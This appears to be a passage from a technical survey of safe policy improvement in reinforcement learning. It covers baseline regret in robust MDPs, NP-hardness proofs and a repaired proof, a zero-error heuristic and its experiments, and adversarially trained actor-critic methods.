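The proof measures both policies from the baseline. The shortfall equals the true advantage of π* over the baseline minus the true advantage of π_S. The advantage of π_S is at least its minimum over U, and that minimum is at least as high as the one for π*, because π_S maximises it. Therefore

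shortfall ≤ [ J(π*, P*) − J(π_B, P*) ] − min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π*, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

The method can miss at most the part of the best policy's advantage that remains uncertain given the data. The proof replaces the last minimum with the lowest return of π* minus the highest return of π_B. This leaves two gaps, one between π*'s true return and its lowest return over U, and one between π_B's true return and its highest return over U. The earlier bound limits each gap to 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times that policy's weighted average error.

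The factor is 760 R_max at γ = 0.95 and 19,800 R_max at γ = 0.99. As with the guarantee for the nominal optimum, the formula is uninformative at γ = 0.95 until the error falls below 0.053, but here the error is the sum of the two averages. Reaching that level on the 25-state grid takes about 72,000 visits to each pair that the two policies use, if the visits are spread evenly. The formula needs far more visits to give a tighter limit than the baseline's own shortfall. In the grid experiment of Laroche and colleagues, the baseline returned 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With rewards of at most 1, the formula falls below this difference of 0.2 only after nearly three billion visits to each pair. In practice, the useful part of the result is that π_S is no worse than the baseline.

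Petrik and colleagues show that the formula cannot be improved in general. In a version of their example, the baseline's action returns 1 and the alternative returns 1.2 in the true model, but both return 1.1 in a second plausible model. No policy has a positive guaranteed improvement, so the baseline is a valid solution, and its shortfall of 0.2 equals the sum of the 0.1 errors in the two policies' returns. The alternative is also a valid solution, and an organisation could choose it by breaking ties in favour of the higher nominal return. But if the alternative returned slightly less than 1.1 in the second model, the baseline would be the only solution.

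Petrik and colleagues also prove this bound for the reward-adjusted MDP with a similar acceptance test, so the bound cannot rank baseline regret minimisation, the robust MDP and the reward-adjusted MDP. One step in the proof bounds the two returns separately, which discards the cancellation that distinguishes baseline regret from the other two. The inequality before that step does show the difference. In the ±10 example, the best policy's advantage is 1 in every model, so the inequality limits the shortfall to 0, while the acceptance test keeps the baseline and misses the full gain of 1.

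### Regret against the best possible policy

In decision theory, "regret" more often means the gap to the best policy that the organisation could have chosen if it had known the true model. Minimising the largest such gap gives a different objective:

min_π max_{P ∈ U} [ max_π′ J(π′, P) − J(π, P) ]

The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s. In 2009, *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor) and work by Regan and Boutilier proposed it for MDPs with unknown rewards, as a less conservative alternative to worst-case return. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extended it to unknown transition probabilities. Petrik and colleagues distinguish their objective from Xu and Mannor's.

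The baseline does not appear in this formula, so the solution is the same whatever policy the organisation uses now, which is enough to make it unsafe. In the earlier example, the choice is between a known return of 1 and the baseline's action, whose return could be anything from 0 to 3 and is actually 2. If a policy takes the baseline's action with probability q, its regret is q when that action returns 0 and 2(1 − q) when it returns 3. These regrets are equal at q = 2/3.

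| Objective | Chosen policy | Return if the baseline's action returns 0 | Return if it returns 3 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case return | known action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest regret against the baseline | baseline's action | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest regret against the best policy | baseline's action two thirds of the time | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

The three objectives lead to three different policies. The one with the lowest regret against the best policy never falls more than 0.67 short of the best possible return, but in the true environment it earns 0.33 less than the baseline.

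No baseline can beat a model's best policy, so a policy's regret against the baseline is never larger than its regret against the best policy. If its regret against the best policy is at most 0.67 for every model in U, the policy satisfies the safety condition with a slack ζ of 0.67. When there is a lot of uncertainty, however, the slack obtained this way may be larger than any improvement the organisation hopes for.

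Regret against the best policy makes more sense when there is no baseline, or when missed opportunities matter as much as losses. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) recommend it for settings such as medical decisions, where regulators have to examine a fixed policy before anyone uses it.

### Algorithms for regret against the best policy

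Minimising this regret is also NP-hard, a result that Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, credit to Xu and Mannor. Their own approach replaces U with a finite list of sampled models P₁, P₂, and so on. Each sample is a complete MDP, so the list can represent dependence between states that a rectangular set leaves out. The best return in each sample is a constant that ordinary dynamic programming finds in advance. The problem is then to minimise a number ρ subject to

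ρ ≥ max_π′ J(π′, P_q) − J(π, P_q) for every sample q

The return on the right multiplies the policy's action probabilities by values that also depend on the policy. For deterministic policies the probabilities are 0 or 1, so a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent these products exactly. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues rewrite each product as a difference of two squares and approximate the squares with straight-line segments. Shorter segments reduce the error but make the program larger.

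The programs grow quickly with the number of samples, so Ahmed and colleagues choose samples whose optimal policies differ as much as possible. They also propose two substitutes for regret that are easier to minimise.

Cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR) compares the immediate reward of each action with the largest immediate reward available in the same state, and adds up the differences. Dynamic programming can minimise it when the uncertainty is independent across states and time steps. But CEMR ignores where an action leads. In one example, an agent starts at one end of a row of three cells, with a reward only in the cell at the other end. Staying in the first cell has a CEMR of zero because no action there earns an immediate reward, although the best policy is to move to the reward.

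One-step regret (OSR) leads to a local search that changes the policy at one time step and holds it fixed at all the others. Earlier actions determine how often each state occurs at that step, and later actions determine what each choice there is worth, so the return is linear in the action probabilities being changed. A small linear program finds the best change. The algorithm sweeps backwards through the time steps until no single change reduces the maximum regret, so it may stop at a policy that only a combination of changes could improve. In tests on inventory control and disaster rescue, OSR consistently gave lower maximum regret than the other methods, including direct approximation of the regret.

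Rigter and colleagues instead break the regret itself into steps. For a single model, with discounting added to match the notation used here, their equation is

reg(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ V*(s) − Q*(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) reg(s′) ]

where V* and Q* are the values under the best policy for that model. The difference V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is the long-run cost of taking a once instead of the best action. In the row of three cells, staying put now has a positive cost because it delays the reward. The derivation never uses the fact that the comparison policy is the best one, so the equation also gives the regret against the baseline if the baseline's values replace V* and Q*.

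Rigter and colleagues minimise the maximum regret by value iteration, letting nature choose a sampled model after each action. They state that the result is exact for (s,a)-rectangular sets and that a deterministic policy is then enough. The example with the known return of 1 contradicts this. For the known action, nature chooses the model in which the other action returns 3, giving a regret of 2. For the other action, which is the baseline's, it chooses the model in which that action returns 0, giving a regret of 1. The algorithm therefore always takes the baseline's action, with a maximum regret of 1, although the mixture achieves 0.67. This happens because V* depends on the whole model, so nature's choices for different actions can contradict each other even when the set is rectangular. The computed regret is still a valid upper bound.

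For other sets, making nature keep the same model for n steps at a time reduces this pessimism. The decision-maker also chooses a plan for those n steps. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the computed regret, but the size of each optimisation problem grows exponentially with n.

The tests covered medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider navigating forecast currents in the Norwegian Sea. Larger values of n clearly reduced the maximum regret. The mixed-integer program for deterministic policies also did well on the problems it could solve, but it did not finish within ten minutes on the medical problem. CEMR did poorly on all three problems, whereas only OSR beat it in the inventory tests of Ahmed and colleagues. The rewards probably explain much of the difference. In the medical problem, the cost depends only on the patient's health on the last day, so comparing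 immediate costs doesn't help choose any earlier treatment.

Replacing the best return in each sample with the baseline's return, J(π_B, P_q), would adapt the sampled program of Ahmed and colleagues to safe policy improvement. The baseline's return is also a constant, so the program becomes no harder to solve. But the safety proof requires the true model to be in the set, and a finite list of samples will almost never contain it.

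## Why minimising baseline regret is NP-hard

Dynamic programming solves robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular sets, but it does not work for baseline regret. By Theorem 6 of Petrik and colleagues, finding the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline is NP-hard even for these sets. So is evaluating a fixed policy π, which means finding the model in which π gains least over the baseline. An organisation with a single candidate policy may therefore be unable to compute how far that policy could fall below the baseline.

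The printed proof does not establish NP-hardness for (s,a)-rectangular sets, because it requires nature's choices for different actions to agree. A 2026 proof repairs the result for evaluation.

### Satisfiability

A Boolean formula combines variables that are true or false using "and", "or" and "not". One example is

(a or b) and (not a or b)

Each bracket is a clause, and each appearance of a variable in a clause, negated or not, is a literal. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Any assignment with b true satisfies this formula.

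Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and no known algorithm solves every formula in polynomial time. Every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time, so we can prove that another problem is NP-hard by translating satisfiability into it, also in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction.

### One choice by nature, two value functions

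In a robust Bellman update, nature picks the next-state distribution with the lowest expected value. This choice doesn't depend on how often the policy reaches the state-action pair, because doubling the visits doubles the loss without changing which distribution is worst.

Under baseline regret, each next state has two values, one for the new policy and one for the baseline. Suppose both policies take the same action in some state, and nature chooses whether that action leads to x or y. From x, the new policy collects 5 and the baseline 6. From y, the new policy collects 3 and the baseline 2. Nature minimises the new policy's return minus the baseline's.

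| Discounted visits, new policy | Discounted visits, baseline | Difference if nature picks x | Difference if nature picks y | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | x |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | y |

Both rows have the same values, but the worst choice changes with the visits. The visits depend on nature's choices in earlier states, and the values depend on its choices in later ones. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end, therefore can no longer solve the problem one state at a time.

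Petrik and colleagues describe nature's task as finding one policy for two MDPs. Each of the two fixed policies gives nature an MDP, and nature must make the same choices in both. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes a similar difficulty for a decision-maker who needs one policy for several possible models. Because the model is unknown, the value function no longer gives the value of a state.

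### Turning a formula into two returns

The reduction of Petrik and colleagues makes nature write down an assignment, which the two policies then check in different ways. It uses two kinds of state:

- Each variable has one state, where nature answers T or F.
- Each literal has two states, a T-state and an F-state, where nature answers 1 or 0. A 1 in the T-state means that this literal treats its variable as true. A 1 in the F-state means that it treats the variable as false.

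An answer is nature's choice of where the process goes next.

The new policy checks the clauses. A positive literal passes if its T-state has a 1 and its F-state has a 0, and a negated literal passes if its T-state has a 0 and its F-state has a 1. When a literal passes, the process moves to the next clause. The policy receives −1 if every clause contains a literal that passes, and 0 otherwise.

The baseline checks consistency. For each variable, it reads nature's answer and then visits the T-states of all that variable's literals if the answer was T, or their F-states if it was F. It receives +1 if it finds a 1 every time, and 0 otherwise. Each literal needs two states because a Markov process has no memory, so the current state must record whether the check is for "true" or "false".

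For the example formula, suppose nature sets both variables to true and answers accordingly:

| Literal | Answers needed to pass (T-state, F-state) | Nature's answers | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first clause | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| b, first clause | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| not a, second clause | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | no |
| b, second clause | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |

Both clauses contain a literal that passes, so the new policy receives −1. Every T-state contains a 1, so the baseline receives +1. The difference is −2, the lowest possible.

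Conversely, a difference of −2 always gives a satisfying assignment. Suppose a clause passes because of a literal without "not". Its F-state must contain a 0. If nature had answered F for the variable, the baseline would have visited that F-state and failed. The answer must be T, which makes the literal true. The same argument works for negated literals, so every clause is true under nature's assignment.

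Adding a third clause, "not b", makes the formula unsatisfiable. Nature can still make every clause pass by setting b to true in the first two clauses and false in the third, but then the consistency check fails and the difference is only −1. Probabilities between 0 and 1 don't help, because neither policy visits a state twice. The difference is therefore linear in each probability separately, and its minimum occurs when they are all 0 or 1. The minimum is −2 for a satisfiable formula and −1 for an unsatisfiable one, so an algorithm that computed it in polynomial time would also solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

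### The gap in the printed proof

This argument works only if nature makes the same choices for both policies. Petrik and colleagues combine the two checks into one robust MDP by giving every state two actions. Action a₁ follows the transitions of the clause check, and a₂ follows those of the consistency check. The new policy always takes a₁, and the baseline always takes a₂.

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, however, nature's choice for (s,a₁) does not restrict its choice for (s,a₂). For the unsatisfiable formula, nature can make b false in the third clause for the new policy and true there for the baseline. Both checks then succeed and the difference is −2, as it is for a satisfiable formula, so the construction no longer distinguishes satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas.

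Evaluation is in fact easy whenever the two policies have no uncertain state-action pair in common. Nature can then choose separately for each policy:

min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ] = min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P) − max_{P ∈ U} J(π_B, P)

Dynamic programming computes both terms on the right. The acceptance test compares the same two terms, so baseline regret has no advantage over the test for such a pair of policies. Returns can cancel only if the policies share some uncertainty, and this sharing can also make evaluation hard.

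The July 2016 version by Petrik and colleagues and the conference version contain the same construction. The NeurIPS reviews do not mention this gap, though one reviewer found the proof hard to follow and objected that the theorem must specify how the input describes U. If the input listed every model separately, the list would be very long, and nature's minimisation would take time polynomial in its length. The objection is easy to meet by describing U one state-action pair at a time. With two extreme distributions at each of 100 pairs, a description of 100 short entries represents 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

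The printed construction would work for an s-rectangular set that forces nature to choose the same response to both actions in a state. But the theorem is about (s,a)-rectangular sets, so it needs a different proof.

### A proof that works for (s,a)-rectangular sets

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, supply one for evaluation. They note that the 2016 paper proved the claim only under a restrictive constraint on the policies, and they remove this constraint. Their construction separates nature's answer from the policies' reactions to it:

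1. A question state has only one action, so both policies face the same uncertain state-action pair.
2. Nature's answer, 0 or 1, moves the process to one of two outcome states.
3. In the outcome state, the policies take different actions with known transitions. One action continues the clause check and the other continues the consistency check.

Rectangularity no longer lets nature give the policies different answers, because there is only one pair at which to answer.

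In the notation used here, the baseline checks the clauses and receives +1 if they pass. The new policy picks one variable at random, checks whether it is consistent, and receives −1 if it is. The baseline regret is therefore the sum of the probabilities that the two checks pass. It can reach 2 if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, either the clause check fails or at least one of the n variables is inconsistent, so the regret is at most 2 − 1/n. For the unsatisfiable formula with two variables, the maximum is 1.5.

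Engelen and colleagues state the result as coNP-hardness because they ask whether the regret stays below a threshold in every model. The opposite question, whether the regret exceeds the threshold in some model, is NP-hard. In this construction, one such model is enough to answer yes, and a computer can check it quickly. No similarly short proof is known for every case where no such model exists.

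Their proof lets nature divide the probability between two next states in any way. These choices form an L1 ball of radius 1 around equal probabilities if the data or prior knowledge rule out all other next states. The set U of Petrik and colleagues also lets nature move probability to any other state, which could bypass the checks. Neither construction directly covers that case.

The full problem needs another step, because the organisation could choose a policy that avoids the consistency check. Petrik and colleagues handle this by subtracting 3 from the reward each time the baseline's action is used, so that the intended new policy is the best one. The total subtracted from the baseline's return must be the same in every model, however, because if a failed check ended the baseline's path early, nature could reduce that total by making the check fail.

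The same idea should work in the repaired construction. Engelen and colleagues lengthen the shorter paths so that all paths have the same number of steps. The baseline could continue to lose reward during these extra steps, with a fixed total loss C. If each loss is large enough, the consistency check is the best policy in every model, and the largest guaranteed improvement is C − 2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This is a sketch and not a published proof. Engelen and colleagues' theorem about choosing a policy instead concerns regret against the best possible policy, which they prove is both NP-hard and coNP-hard to minimise for (s,a)-rectangular sets.

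### When the baseline's transitions are known

Proposition 7 of Petrik and colleagues identifies a case in which the full problem is easy. Suppose there is no error at any pair the baseline uses:

e(s, π_B(s)) = 0 for every state s

All models in U then agree on what happens under the baseline, so J(π_B, P) is a constant, J(π_B). Taking it out of the minimisation gives

max_π min_{P ∈ U} [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ] = max_π min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P) − J(π_B)

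The policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is therefore the one with the highest worst-case return. It can be found by solving an ordinary robust MDP, which takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. The resulting policy is then safe without an acceptance test.

The condition only needs to hold in states the baseline can reach, because errors in other states do not affect its return. If the baseline randomises, the transitions must be known for every action it might take in each state it can reach.

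A finite log alone cannot satisfy this condition exactly, because the error bound e(s,a) is never zero. The condition holds exactly only if the organisation knows the baseline's transitions from another source, such as the physics of a machine. It may hold approximately when the log is long, and the next section describes a heuristic based on this.

Another easy case arises when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. A policy's discounted visits then do not depend on nature, and the difference in return is

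Σ_{s,a} [ visits of π to (s,a) − visits of π_B to (s,a) ] · R(s,a)

This is linear in the rewards. If linear constraints describe the plausible rewards, a linear program can find the best policy. This makes the earlier example with two types of customer easy, since each episode is a single offer.

Petrik and colleagues leave the search for other uncertainty sets that make the problem tractable to future work.

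### What NP-hardness rules out

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can minimise baseline regret in polynomial time on every instance. Many instances are still easy. In the ±10 example, the uncertain parts of the two returns cancel, so the answer is clear without any search.

The number of uncertain pairs that the two policies share predicts the difficulty of evaluation better than the number of states does. Suppose that neither policy can return to a shared pair after leaving it. The difference in return is then linear in nature's choice at each shared pair, so only the extreme distributions need checking. Once these choices are fixed, each remaining uncertain pair affects only one policy, so two runs of dynamic programming, one for each policy, can handle the rest. If each shared pair has two extreme distributions, 10 pairs require 1,024 such calculations, 20 require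 about a million and 40 require about a trillion.

This method can fail if a policy can return to a shared pair. Engelen and colleagues give an example with γ = 1/2. From the start, the process moves to a state worth 2 with probability 1 − x and to a second state with probability x. The baseline returns from the second state to the start, while the new policy ends up there with nothing. Their returns are (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and 1 − x, so the baseline regret is

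x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

The regret is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, but it reaches 7 − 4√3, or about 0.07, at x = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.54. Someone who checked only the extreme models would wrongly conclude that the new policy is never worse than the baseline. Because the worst case can involve square roots, exact evaluation is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, the open problem mentioned earlier.

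Approximating the regret to within a sufficiently small error is also NP-hard. In the repaired proof, an algorithm that always computed the regret with an error below 1/(2n) could be used to distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the regret to arbitrary accuracy in time polynomial in the input length and the number of digits required. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion about worst-case returns for non-rectangular sets.

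The proof by Engelen and colleagues does not rule out an approximation algorithm with an error of 1% of the largest possible return. To offset discounting, they multiply the final payoffs by γ^(−H), where H is the number of steps in each path. With their discount factor of 0.9025 and H = 100, the payoffs are about 28,500. For ten variables, the gap of 0.1 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is less than four millionths of that, which is too small for such an algorithm to detect.

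*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) considers a related problem, in which a decision-maker must use one policy in every MDP of a set and wants the highest average reward. For episodes of three or more steps, deciding whether a policy can reach a given average is NP-complete, and guaranteeing any fixed fraction greater than 7/8 of the best average is NP-hard. These results do not transfer directly to baseline regret, where nature faces only two MDPs and its objective is a low return in one and a high return in the other.

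Exact methods can still be useful on problems of moderate size. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle (2021) notes that maximising a weighted average of returns over several models is NP-hard, but mixed-integer programs can find exact solutions. These programs search over policies for a given list of models. For baseline regret over a full uncertainty set, an exact method must also search over the models in that set, and stopping that search early can miss the model in which the new policy does worst.

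## Approximate methods for minimising baseline regret

Baseline regret is easy to minimise when the baseline's transitions are known exactly. Petrik and colleagues built a heuristic on this special case by treating those transitions as known even when they are not.

### Setting the baseline's errors to zero

For a deterministic baseline, the heuristic has two steps:

1. Replace the error bound e(s,a) with ẽ(s,a), which is 0 if a = π_B(s) and e(s,a) otherwise.
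2. Solve the robust MDP for the smaller uncertainty set Ũ that ẽ defines, and deploy the solution.

The baseline has the same return, J(π_B, P̂), under every model in Ũ, so this solution also minimises baseline regret over Ũ. Computing it requires solving only one ordinary robust MDP, so the fast methods for L1 sets apply, and there is no acceptance test.

Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for the zero-error assumption. The log often comes from running the baseline, so it may contain plenty of data on the baseline's actions. And errors in the transition probabilities often affect both policies similarly, so they have little effect on the difference in return.

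The ±10 example illustrates the second reason. Both policies take the baseline's action in the shared state, so the heuristic sets the error there to zero and uses the state's estimated value, v. The better policy is then worth 1 + v and the baseline is worth v. The heuristic therefore picks the better policy whatever v is, unlike the acceptance test.

The heuristic can also keep the baseline in some states and change it in others. In the earlier example with two types of customer, suppose each estimate lies in the middle of its range. For type A, the alternative offer sells with a probability of at least 0.7, compared with an estimated 0.5 for the baseline's offer, so the heuristic switches. For type B, the alternative's lower bound is only 0.3, against the same estimate of 0.5 for the baseline's offer, so the heuristic keeps the baseline. Exact minimisation of baseline regret gives the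 same policy.

However, the exact method compares the alternative's lowest plausible value with the baseline's highest, which is 0.6 for type A, while the heuristic compares that lowest value with the baseline's estimated value. If the alternative's range for type A were 0.55 to 0.75, the heuristic would still switch to the alternative, although the switch could lose sales.

The heuristic can also always return a deterministic policy, because Ũ is (s,a)-rectangular. This can reduce the improvement it guarantees. In the example where an even mixture of two actions guarantees an improvement of 1/2, the heuristic picks one of the two actions, depending on the estimate, and guarantees no improvement.

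### Why the guarantee no longer holds

The safety proof no longer applies, because Ũ contains P* only if the estimated probabilities for the baseline's action are exact in every state, and estimates from a finite log almost never are.

The heuristic can do worse than the baseline when the log underestimates the baseline's return. Suppose the baseline's action returns 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, and a known action returns 1.5. After three trials, the heuristic abandons the baseline's action if at most one trial succeeded. This happens in 26% of logs, and the organisation then earns 1.5 instead of an average of 2. The exact method would keep the baseline in all these cases, because three trials are too few to rule out an average return above 1.5.

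The heuristic is also risky when the baseline generated the whole log, because it sets the error to zero for the baseline's action in every state, including states the baseline rarely reaches. Suppose the baseline's first action ends the episode with a return of 6 in 99% of cases and leads to a state x in the other 1%. In x, the baseline's action returns 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Another first action is known to always lead to x.

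The baseline avoids x, so its log contains little data about it, with only about two visits in 200 episodes. If the baseline earns 10 on both visits, which has a probability of 0.09, the heuristic assigns x a value of 10 and produces a policy that always goes there. The true return of this policy is 3, compared with 5.97 for the baseline.

A lemma that Petrik and colleagues prove for other purposes can bound the damage. Let π_H be the heuristic's policy, and let P′ be a model that agrees with P̂ on the baseline's actions and with P* on all others. If the error bounds hold, P′ belongs to Ũ, so π_H does at least as well as the baseline in P′. Moving from P′ to P* changes only the transitions for the baseline's actions, by at most e(s, π_B(s)) in each state. The lemma then gives

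J(π_B, P*) − J(π_H, P*) ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_s [ d_B(s, π_B(s)) + d_H(s, π_B(s)) ] · e(s, π_B(s))

where d_B and d_H are the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend at each pair in the real environment. The heuristic is therefore safe up to a slack ζ equal to the right-hand side. With γ = 0.95 the factor in front is 380 R_max, too large for the bound to be of practical use. But it does locate the risk. The term with d_H is large when the new policy often visits states that the baseline seldom reached.

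### The customer grid

Petrik and colleagues tested the heuristic on a model of customers using a website. The states form a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. The column represents the stage of the customer's interaction with the site, and the row a less visible attribute, such as overall satisfaction. Rewards depend only on the column and range from −3 to 5, with the highest in the last column.

The four actions are left, right, up and down. Left and right move the customer one column but fail with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and a failure sends the customer to a random column. Up and down change the row and also send the customer to a random column. The baseline is the best policy for someone who ignores the row, so it cannot deliberately move customers to a row where left and right usually work.

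A uniformly random policy collected the data, so the argument that the baseline has generated plenty of data on its own actions does not apply. The experiment compared the heuristic with three other methods: optimising the nominal model, the robust MDP with its acceptance test, and the reward-adjusted MDP with a similar test. It used up to 3,000 observed transitions and averaged the improvement over 40 runs.

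Petrik and colleagues report that the heuristic reliably found safe policies and did significantly better than the other methods when there were few samples, where the nominal optimum could be much worse than the baseline. The reward-adjusted MDP was extremely conservative.

The improvement with smaller samples is surprising given the error bound derived earlier, which is 8.11/√N(s,a) for 36 states and δ = 0.05. If the visits are spread evenly, 3,000 samples give 21 visits to each of the 144 state-action pairs and a bound of 1.78. Nature could then move 89% of the probability to the worst state, and hardly any alternative would beat the baseline's action. The improvement must therefore come from pairs with many more visits than average, or from a tighter error bound.

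An average over 40 runs is also limited evidence of safety, because a good average can include a few very bad runs. Even if none of the 40 runs had fallen below the baseline, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

### Battery arbitrage

In the second experiment, a battery owner buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The state consists of the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price. Charging and discharging wear the battery out, and the reward is the profit minus the cost of this wear. The discount factor is 0.9999.

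Petrik and colleagues chose this problem because physics describes the battery well, while price movements are uncertain. The log is needed only to estimate the transition probabilities between 10 price levels, instead of separate estimates for 1,000 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05 and samples spread evenly over the price levels, the error bound is 0.49 for 1,000 samples and 0.21 for 5,500.

The baseline came from the same problem with the 10 price levels merged into 3, which Petrik and colleagues describe as realistic but simplified. Low prices occur more often than high ones, so the uncertainty varies considerably between states.

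The heuristic gave the best average result over 5 runs in most cases, and the robust MDP performed about as well as the nominal optimum. But the differences are tiny, with the results plotted on a scale from a loss of 0.20% to a gain of 0.15%. Merging the price levels probably reduced the baseline's performance only slightly, which left little room for improvement. Five runs are too few to rank the methods firmly when the differences are this small.

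The heuristic's assumption also fits this problem poorly. The battery owner's actions do not affect prices, so every action in a state has the same price transitions. As written, the heuristic treats these transitions as known if the owner follows the baseline and as uncertain otherwise, which favours the baseline's action for no statistical reason. An uncertainty set that required price transitions to be the same for every action would be more accurate, but it would not be (s,a)-rectangular.

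Neither experiment compares the heuristic with an exact solution, so it is unclear how much of the largest guaranteed improvement the heuristic achieves.

### Three objections

Laroche and colleagues left the heuristic out of their benchmarks and gave three reasons.

First, assuming no error for the baseline's actions is very restrictive. If the baseline has some chance of taking every action in every state, as it did in all their experiments, then ẽ is zero everywhere, Ũ contains only the nominal model, and the heuristic simply optimises that model. It would therefore be as unsafe as the nominal optimum in the one-decision example with ten rarely tried actions.

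This objection does not apply to a deterministic baseline, the only kind for which Petrik and colleagues define the heuristic. Another way to extend the heuristic to randomised baselines is to remove the error only for the baseline's most likely action in each state. In the one-decision example, this version would always take the usual action and raise the return from 0.57 to 0.60. But the baseline's return would then vary between the models in Ũ, so solving the robust MDP would no longer minimise baseline regret even over Ũ.

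Their second objection is that the method takes too much computation to test its safety empirically, except on simple tasks. However, they included the robust MDP in their benchmarks, and the heuristic solves a problem of the same kind and size. The objection has also weakened since 2019, because at the speed of the homotopy method on the cart-pole problem, 100,000 repetitions of 100 robust updates would take about 45 minutes.

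The third objection is that the heuristic needs a conservative safety test to keep any guarantee, and this test always failed in their experiments. This is a serious problem for deterministic baselines too. In the ±10 example, the test again rejects the better policy when added to the heuristic.

| Objection | Baseline that uses every action | Deterministic baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces to plain optimisation | holds | does not hold |
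| Too much computation to test for safety | mostly outdated | mostly outdated |
| Needs a test that rejects nearly everything | holds | holds |

### Playing against a critic

More recent methods approximately optimise the same objective as Petrik and colleagues, using an adversary that searches for the scenario in which the new policy performs worst relative to a reference policy. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, as opposed to absolute pessimism, which maximises the worst-case return. These methods use neural networks, so they can handle continuous states and actions, for which visit counts are not available.

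In ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), the method of Cheng and colleagues, the reference is the policy that collected the data. The adversary chooses a critic f(s,a), a function that estimates action values. Let f(s,π) be the average of f(s,a) over the actions that π might take in s. The method uses two quantities, both averaged over the log:

L(π, f) = average of [ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ]

E(π, f) = average of [ f(s,a) − R(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P*(s′|s,a) f(s′,π) ]²

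L measures how much higher the critic scores the new policy's actions than the logged ones, and E measures how badly the critic violates the Bellman equation. P* is unknown, so the algorithm estimates E from the observed transitions. The new policy maximises L(π, f_π), where f_π is the critic that minimises L(π, f) + β E(π, f). The weight β ≥ 0 determines how closely the critic must fit the data.

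The safety argument uses a standard identity. Imagine that the baseline acts for some time and π then takes over. Each step by which π takes over earlier changes the return by the advantage of π's action over the baseline's in the current state. Adding up these changes gives

(1−γ) [ J(π, P*) − J(π_B, P*) ] = L(π, Q_π)

where Q_π is the true action-value function of π. It satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so E(π, Q_π) = 0. Since f_π minimises the critic's objective,

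L(π, Q_π) ≥ L(π, f_π) + β E(π, f_π) ≥ L(π, f_π)

The policy thus maximises a lower bound on its true improvement. If π is the baseline, L is zero for every critic, so the maximum is at least zero and the solution is safe for any β. These results hold if the class of critics contains Q_π for every policy considered, the class of policies contains the baseline, and the logged data are unlimited.

### How the penalty depends on the data

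For example, suppose each episode has one decision, and the baseline takes action 1 in 90% of episodes and action 2 in 10%, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. The critic can assign each action any value between 0 and 1. If the new policy moves a probability q from action 1 to action 2, the critic raises the value of action 1 by q/(1.8β) and lowers that of action 2 by q/(0.2β), as long as both values stay within this range. The change is nine times as large for action 2 because the log contains one-ninth as much data on it.

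| β | Probability moved to action 2 | Critic's values | Lower bound on the gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.605, 0.755 | 0.135 | 0.18 |

With β = 0, the critic's objective does not depend on the rewards, so the critic can rate any departure from the baseline as worse, and the method imitates the baseline. As β grows, the policy moves further towards the better action.

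The averages in L and E do not depend on how many episodes the log contains, so β has to reflect the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with N transitions, the policy can fall below the baseline by at most a slack proportional to

√(D/N) + βV_max D/N

plus the error from imperfect policy optimisation. Here D measures how complex the classes of critics and policies are, and V_max is the largest possible return. If β grows no faster than √N, the slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

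The theorem sets β proportional to N^(2/3) to come close to the best policy that the data cover. Both the shortfall and the slack then shrink only as 1/N^(1/3), so reducing them by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as much data, rather than the 100 times needed at a rate of 1/N^(1/2).

The theoretical algorithm alternates between finding the worst critic for the current policy and improving the policy slightly against that critic. After the last round, it runs each episode with a policy picked at random from all the rounds. The practical version replaces both steps with gradient updates of neural networks. The critic's learning rate is 1,000 times the policy's, so that the critic stays close to its best response to the policy.

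### Playing against a model

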